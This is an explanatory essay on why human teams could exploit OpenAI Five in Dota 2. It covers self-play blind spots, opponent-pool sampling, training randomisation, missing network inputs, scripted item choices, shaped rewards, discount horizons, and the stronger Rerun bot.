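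This depends on the ten wins being consecutive, as ONE Esports reports. If the team needed 30 games to get them, a 22% chance per game would produce at least ten wins about one time in ten. Strength and luck could then reasonably explain the result.

Most of the other winning teams won only once. Their wins don't need a special explanation, because a strong team with a 10% or 20% chance would sometimes beat Five after a good draft and a good start. Alpha Red's win may have been like this. Alpha Red was a professional team that won one game with more kills than Five, and no report describes an unusual plan.

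The two explanations also overlap, because the winning strategy was hard to carry out. Players had to kill creep waves deep in enemy territory, judge when Five's group was coming, and leave in time, while their teammates did the same in other lanes. A hero who stayed too long could give Five an uneven fight in its favor. One-off wins didn't become more common as players shared notes, so either few teams tried to copy the plan, or knowing it wasn't enough to make it work.

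## Why did training against itself leave these gaps?

Self-play makes a bot good at the situations that come up when it plays copies of itself. Most of the winning tricks led the bots into situations that seldom or never came up in those games. OpenAI knew about this problem and made the training games more varied, which closed some gaps. Others remained because the network lacked some information, a script made the decision, or the rewards favoured other behaviour.

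Nobody seems to have published an experiment that traces a human win in the Arena to one of these causes. OpenAI measured the effects of several training choices, but only in games between bots, so linking a cause to a human win usually takes some guesswork.

### Opponents from a single family

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Berner and colleagues included the older versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which a policy forgets how to play against most opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat the version just before it.

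Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. Suppose a policy always plays rock. Training against itself moves it to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the policy never improves, and anyone who knows its current move wins every time. Also training against old versions weakens this cycle, because a policy that faces all three moves can't do well by always playing the same one.

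Five's training software favoured the old versions that were still hard to beat. Every ten iterations (one iteration took about a minute in April 2019), it added the current version to a pool. Each version *i* in the pool had a score *q*, and its chance *p* of being the next opponent was proportional to e^*q*. A new version started with the highest score in the pool. If an old version won its game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the software lowered the score:

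q_i ← q_i − η / (N × p_i)

Here N is the number of versions in the pool and η is 0.01. In a pool of 100 equally likely versions, N × p is 1, so a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1% less likely to come up. A version that comes up a tenth as often loses 0.1 per defeat. Because rarer versions are picked less often but lose more per defeat, the two effects cancel out. On average, a version's score falls by η × w / N per game against the pool, where w is the current policy's win rate against that version. An old version's score therefore fell faster the more reliably the current policy beat it.

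This is a sensible way to find the hardest old opponents, but they all came from the same training run. If none of them had ever killed creep waves behind the enemy's towers while teammates attacked elsewhere, changing how often they played wouldn't have produced an opponent that did.

Berner and colleagues compare their method with fictitious play, an older technique in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach ones that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time. OpenAI deployed Five's latest policy instead of an average, and that policy had only approximately learned the best replies, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the network that the public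 played.

Self-play did correct some bad habits. In August 2017, for example, the one-on-one bot was baiting its opponents, but it stopped after a few more hours of training. This was probably easy to correct because a copy that ignored the bait gained an advantage almost immediately.

Creep pulling was much harder to discover because it earns no reward until a tower falls. Berner and colleagues explain that the more steps a policy must take before any reward, the less likely it is to find the right series of steps by chance. If a trick takes 20 correct decisions in a row and the policy makes each one half the time, it will complete the series about once in a million attempts. If the copies it trains against never pull creeps, it also gets no practice at stopping the trick.

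In nadipity's Reddit thread, a user asked whether a network that learns by small adjustments could get from pushing as five to split-pushing. A developer replied that nobody could really measure how far apart two strategies were inside the network, so it might not be a big jump. Another developer said he had expected moving heroes between lanes early in the game to be very hard to learn, because the bots lose some reward at first, but Five had learned it. So an initial loss of reward makes a strategy harder, but not impossible, to find.

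Tricks can also disappear after a bot has found them. *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a blog post from the day before that match, points out that human teams save a surprise strategy for a decisive game, where it only has to work once. In self-play, no game matters more than any other, so bots soon stop using a trick that is easy to counter. Later versions then get less practice against it, except in games against older versions that still use it. The post suggested that if Five lost, it might be because it had learned to deal only with strategies that bots use.

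A developer wrote in nadipity's thread that Five greatly undervalued pushing as a group of five against humans, because it had only ever tried this against itself. Its copies were presumably better than people at defending against it. Five probably missed some easy wins because of this mistake, but I expect it caused few losses.

### Varying the training games

OpenAI's main remedy was randomisation. In March 2017, its first agent had to attack a hero while staying out of reach. It beat other bots, but humans avoided it easily, mainly because they moved in ways that hadn't come up in training, according to the developer Jonathan Raiman, quoted in *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*. The team then made heroes sometimes move faster or slower, or briefly lose the ability to walk, and the agent began to beat humans.

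The same remedy also worked on the one-on-one bot. OpenAI reports that a test player was beating the bot consistently until the team increased the randomisation, and then he started to lose. OpenAI gives no scores, and the bot had presumably kept training in the meantime, so extra practice could explain some of the improvement. Still, the remedy's success in both cases makes the explanation more convincing.

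Randomisation helps because it makes games between copies uneven. If one copy is faster and the other has more health, one has to learn to chase and the other to escape. Both end up in positions that two identical heroes would rarely reach. Human opponents also create unfamiliar positions, but through their decisions.

For Five, OpenAI varied the following:

| What varied | How it varied in training |
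|---|---|
| Heroes' starting strength | Random changes to level, experience, gold, speed, armour, healing rate and other properties |
| Lanes | Each hero had to stay in a random set of lanes until a random time, or lose reward |
| Roshan | His health started anywhere between zero and its full value |
| Line-ups | Five random heroes on each side, from the pool |
| Items | Random additions, removals and swaps in each hero's shopping list |
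| Spells | Random changes to the order in which a hero improved them |

The lane rule dealt with a habit much like the one split-pushers later exploited in Five. At one stage of training, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a strategy that any small change makes worse, even though a very different strategy would be better. The group earned more in the short term but gave up the gold and experience in the other lanes. To break the habit, the training software subtracted 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent outside its assigned lanes. A hero therefore lost slightly more reward for seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying.

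Berner and colleagues later found that the bot learned about as well without the lane rule, so the rule may not have been necessary. But they tested this early in training and rated the results in games against other bots. A bot that got better at defending against human split-pushing might not have scored higher in those games.

The item changes had two limits. New items came from the ones people usually buy for each hero, so strange purchases would have been rare in training too. Berner and colleagues also note that a team with randomly chosen items tends to be weaker than one with the standard list. Five may therefore have mostly faced unusual items that were used badly, whereas a human who buys one normally has a plan for it. Even so, Berner and colleagues say that Five played well against people who bought a wide variety of items.

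Varying a property in training doesn't prepare a bot for every way a player can use it. Five's randomisation code came from the one-on-one bot and varied movement speed, so the 2017 bot had probably practised against faster heroes. It still lost to players who bought Orb of Venom and Wind Lace. The range of speeds in training may have been too narrow, or a faster opponent whose attacks also slow the target may be a different problem. OpenAI doesn't explain these losses.

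Early versions of Five were too weak to fight Roshan and died when they tried, so later versions learned to avoid him. Randomising his health in training changed this, because he sometimes started a game almost dead and the bots learned that killing him could be worthwhile. According to *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery*, they then wasted time checking on him and attacking whenever they saw a chance. He starts real games at full health, so part of what they had learned was wrong. The rewards probably encouraged this too. In the final version, taking the extra life that Roshan drops earned more than twice as much reward as destroying a tier 1 tower.

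Randomisation also works only on the properties that developers think of changing. Developers can easily vary a hero's speed, but there's no obvious setting for creep pulling. OpenAI expected to be able to repair the 2017 exploits, but wrote that the five-a-side game would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". Practising against creep pulling prepares a bot for that tactic, but may not help it with whatever players think of next. A full game of Dota 2 has far too many possible situations to add to training one at a time.

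Five did cope with at least one situation it had never encountered, playing with human teammates in the Arena's cooperative mode. Randomisation may have helped, because a teammate with unusual items or an unusual starting level also behaves differently.

### Information the network didn't receive

More training can't teach a network to respond directly to something missing from its input. OpenAI's developers had to add each kind of information by hand, and they sometimes took a long time to notice that one was missing. For example, the hero Gyrocopter fires a slow missile that opponents can shoot down. nadipity said it took a while to realise that the bots weren't attacking it because the software didn't let them. The developers also didn't give the early bots data on all the trees on the map, which was one reason they left out tangoes, a healing item that a hero uses by eating a tree.

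Shrapnel is a less certain example than it seems. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that Five's input had "until recently" left out the areas covered by the spell. But Berner and colleagues' list of the final network's inputs includes area spells near each hero, on an eight-by-eight grid. The player in nadipity's thread who said in April 2019 that the bots couldn't see Shrapnel may have been describing an older version. If he had watched heroes walk into it in the Arena, Five was probably receiving the information but using it badly.

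Five's trouble with Fissure could also have come from either poor information or too little practice. Each hero's input included a grid showing which nearby ground it could walk on, but it's unclear whether that grid changed when someone cast the spell.

Five also received a list of at most 189 units, with room for 5 heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and one courier per side, plus 15 neutral monsters. If more than 30 enemy creeps were visible, the list kept the ones nearest to Five's heroes. In theory, this could have helped split-pushers, because the first creeps to drop off the list would have been in lanes where Five had no hero. But the network also received a coarse map of the whole battlefield that counted the creeps in each of 100 squares, so it would still have received their approximate positions, though not details such as their health. No one has reported a game that Five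 lost for this reason.

Missing information may explain why Five's heroes got stuck or took damage from particular spells. It doesn't explain split-pushing nearly as well, since Five received the positions of its own towers and their health over the previous two seconds.

### Decisions that people made in advance

Training could do little to improve the decisions that OpenAI had left to scripts, such as which items to buy. The network had some influence on which of the prepared item lists was used in a game, and the script used the network's forecast of how rich each hero would end up to decide who bought shared items such as wards. But the lists were mostly fixed in advance.

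The developers had good reasons for not letting the network control everything. Berner and colleagues found that a network given a new action sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never found the few situations where it helped. The network was also worse than the script at deciding when to buy back. When it took over buyback in every training game at once, its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which both teams misused buyback. OpenAI solved this by letting the network control buyback in a small share of games and slowly increasing that share.

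Some scripts remained because of the deadline. In nadipity's thread, the developers said they had trained Five to choose its own items, with promising results, but ran out of time to use this against OG or in the Arena. They had also trained it to move items between its backpack and its active slots, which it did about as well as the script. In the last few weeks before the OG match, training runs kept slowly going wrong, so the team undid many recent changes and went back to an earlier copy of the network. With a few more months, Five might have had fewer fixed habits in the Arena.

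The rewards were also fixed in advance. OpenAI wanted Five to win, but a win comes at the end of a long game, so it's hard to tell which of thousands of actions deserves the credit. The team therefore gave the network "shaped" rewards for things that usually lead to winning. In the final version:

- winning the game earned each hero 5 points;
- a tier 1 tower earned 2.25, a tier 2 tower 3 and a tier 3 tower 4.5;
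- each of the barracks earned 6;
- a hero lost 1 point for dying;
- gold earned 0.006 points per coin.

The training software subtracted the other team's average reward from each bot's reward, so losing a tower lowered a team's rewards as much as taking one raised them. It also multiplied every reward by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, except the reward for winning. Otherwise the late game, when strong heroes earn gold very quickly, would have dominated the training.

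A policy trained this way learns to collect points, and most of the points come from things other than winning. The nine towers in the three lanes are worth 29.25 points before the reduction over time. If Five destroyed all of them at around 20 minutes, they would still be worth about 10.5 points, about twice the reward for winning.

OpenAI found by accident that a bot could win more often without earning more points. While looking into a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its parameters to zero. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about as many points. Berner and colleagues think training had not found the improvement because it barely changed the points.

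It's less clear how far the rewards explain Five's losses to humans. Berner and colleagues say the rewards probably influenced its style. But the rewards should have taught Five to defend its towers, since losing one lowered its score by as much as taking one raised it. They also shouldn't have made it careless about the end of the game, because after 45 minutes the reduction leaves a tier 3 tower worth only about 0.45 points, while the win is still worth 5. If Five was slow to protect its Ancient, I suspect it had had little practice against a few heroes sneaking in to destroy it.

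OpenAI also tried training on wins and losses alone. The resulting bot learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, but much more slowly than with shaped rewards. It played the early game less well but could coordinate fights later on, while Five had the opposite problem for much of 2018. The experiment was small and the bot finished far below Five's level, so nobody knows whether a full-scale version would have had fewer gaps.

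Finally, Five trained with a pool of only 17 heroes. nadipity said OpenAI had started with heroes that seemed easy for the bots to learn, such as those that attack from a distance and have simple spells. This left out the fast-moving heroes that suit split-pushing, so Five never trained against them. But human teams couldn't choose them either, so the pool may have hidden weaknesses from the public. A user in nadipity's thread calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full game.

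Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, which suggests that a network can learn a larger pool without far more computing power. But a bot could learn to play 80 heroes well and still defend badly against an exploit that none of its copies use.

### How far ahead the rewards counted

Dota 2 players often give something up now to gain more several minutes later. Whether a bot can learn to do this depends partly on its discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1. Each step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon, roughly the length of time over which future rewards count:

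H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is 0.133 / 0.0007, or 190 seconds. The paper gives 180 seconds for this setting, presumably because it rounds γ. A reward one horizon away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Five's horizon rose from 60 seconds early in its training to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. The weights below follow from the formula.

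| Horizon | γ | Weight of a reward 3 minutes away | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 37% | 4% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 61% | 19% |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 81% | 49% |

A bot with a one-minute horizon has almost no reason to protect a tower that will fall in ten minutes. It will prefer a fight that brings an immediate reward, even if that means giving up the gold from two lanes. This could help explain why early versions of Five fought so much and did badly in long games.

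To test the effect, OpenAI continued training a skilled version, first trained with a 180-second horizon, using several different horizons. Bots trained with longer horizons played better against the starting version, up to the longest horizon OpenAI tried (6 to 12 minutes), though each increase helped less than the one before. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a bot to plan over several minutes, which OpenAI and many other researchers had doubted.

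By the Arena, Five's training gave distant rewards enough weight for a slow split-push to matter. If Five still defended badly against split-pushing, too little practice against it seems a better explanation than undervaluing distant rewards.

Memory may have been another limit. The network carried information from step to step, but the training method adjusted what it carried using stretches of only 16 steps, or about two seconds. A network can still learn to remember things for longer, but it gets less direct feedback on whether it remembered the right things. This might explain why, according to one spectator, Five never set a trap for a hero who kept returning to the same lane. As far as I can tell, OpenAI didn't test this.

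### Why a stronger bot could have the same gaps

More training might not have closed these gaps. Rerun, a second bot, won more than 98% of its games against Five, but those games didn't test for exploits.

OpenAI trained Rerun to check a technique it called surgery, which preserved what Five had learned when the team changed its network, its inputs or the version of Dota 2. The team had made more than 20 such changes over ten months. Rerun started from random parameters in May 2019, with all the final settings in place. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for Five. The team stopped once Rerun had clearly passed Five, although Rerun was still improving.

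Rerun's win rate shows that a bot trained in the final environment from the start can end up much stronger than one that has been through repeated changes. But Rerun had the same kinds of opponents, inputs, scripts and shaped rewards, and the same 17 heroes, so its training probably left out many of the same situations. Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and humans.

Suppose a team beats Five 75% of the time by split-pushing, and Rerun beats Five 98% of the time. We can't work out from these figures how the team would do against Rerun; the two would have to play. If Rerun wins because it fights better, a team that refuses to fight might still beat it regularly. If Rerun has also learned to send the right number of defenders, the same plan might never work.

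OpenAI's usual measure of progress had the same limitation. It rated each new version with TrueSkill in games against 83 reference bots, most of which were earlier versions of Five. A rising score showed that the bot was getting better against opponents like itself.

Being stronger does help a bot against human tricks, because a team has to survive long enough to carry out its plan, and fewer teams can do that against a better player. This is probably part of why the public won so rarely against Five. But a bot can get better at fighting in general and still have a specific weakness that players can exploit if they are good enough to survive until then.

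Berner and colleagues explain that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, instead trained in a league of several agents, each of which learned to beat particular groups of the others. An agent in such a league can specialise in finding one opponent's weaknesses, even if it plays poorly in general. This could have given Five practice against plans that its own copies had no reason to use. The developers would still have had to address the missing information and the scripts.
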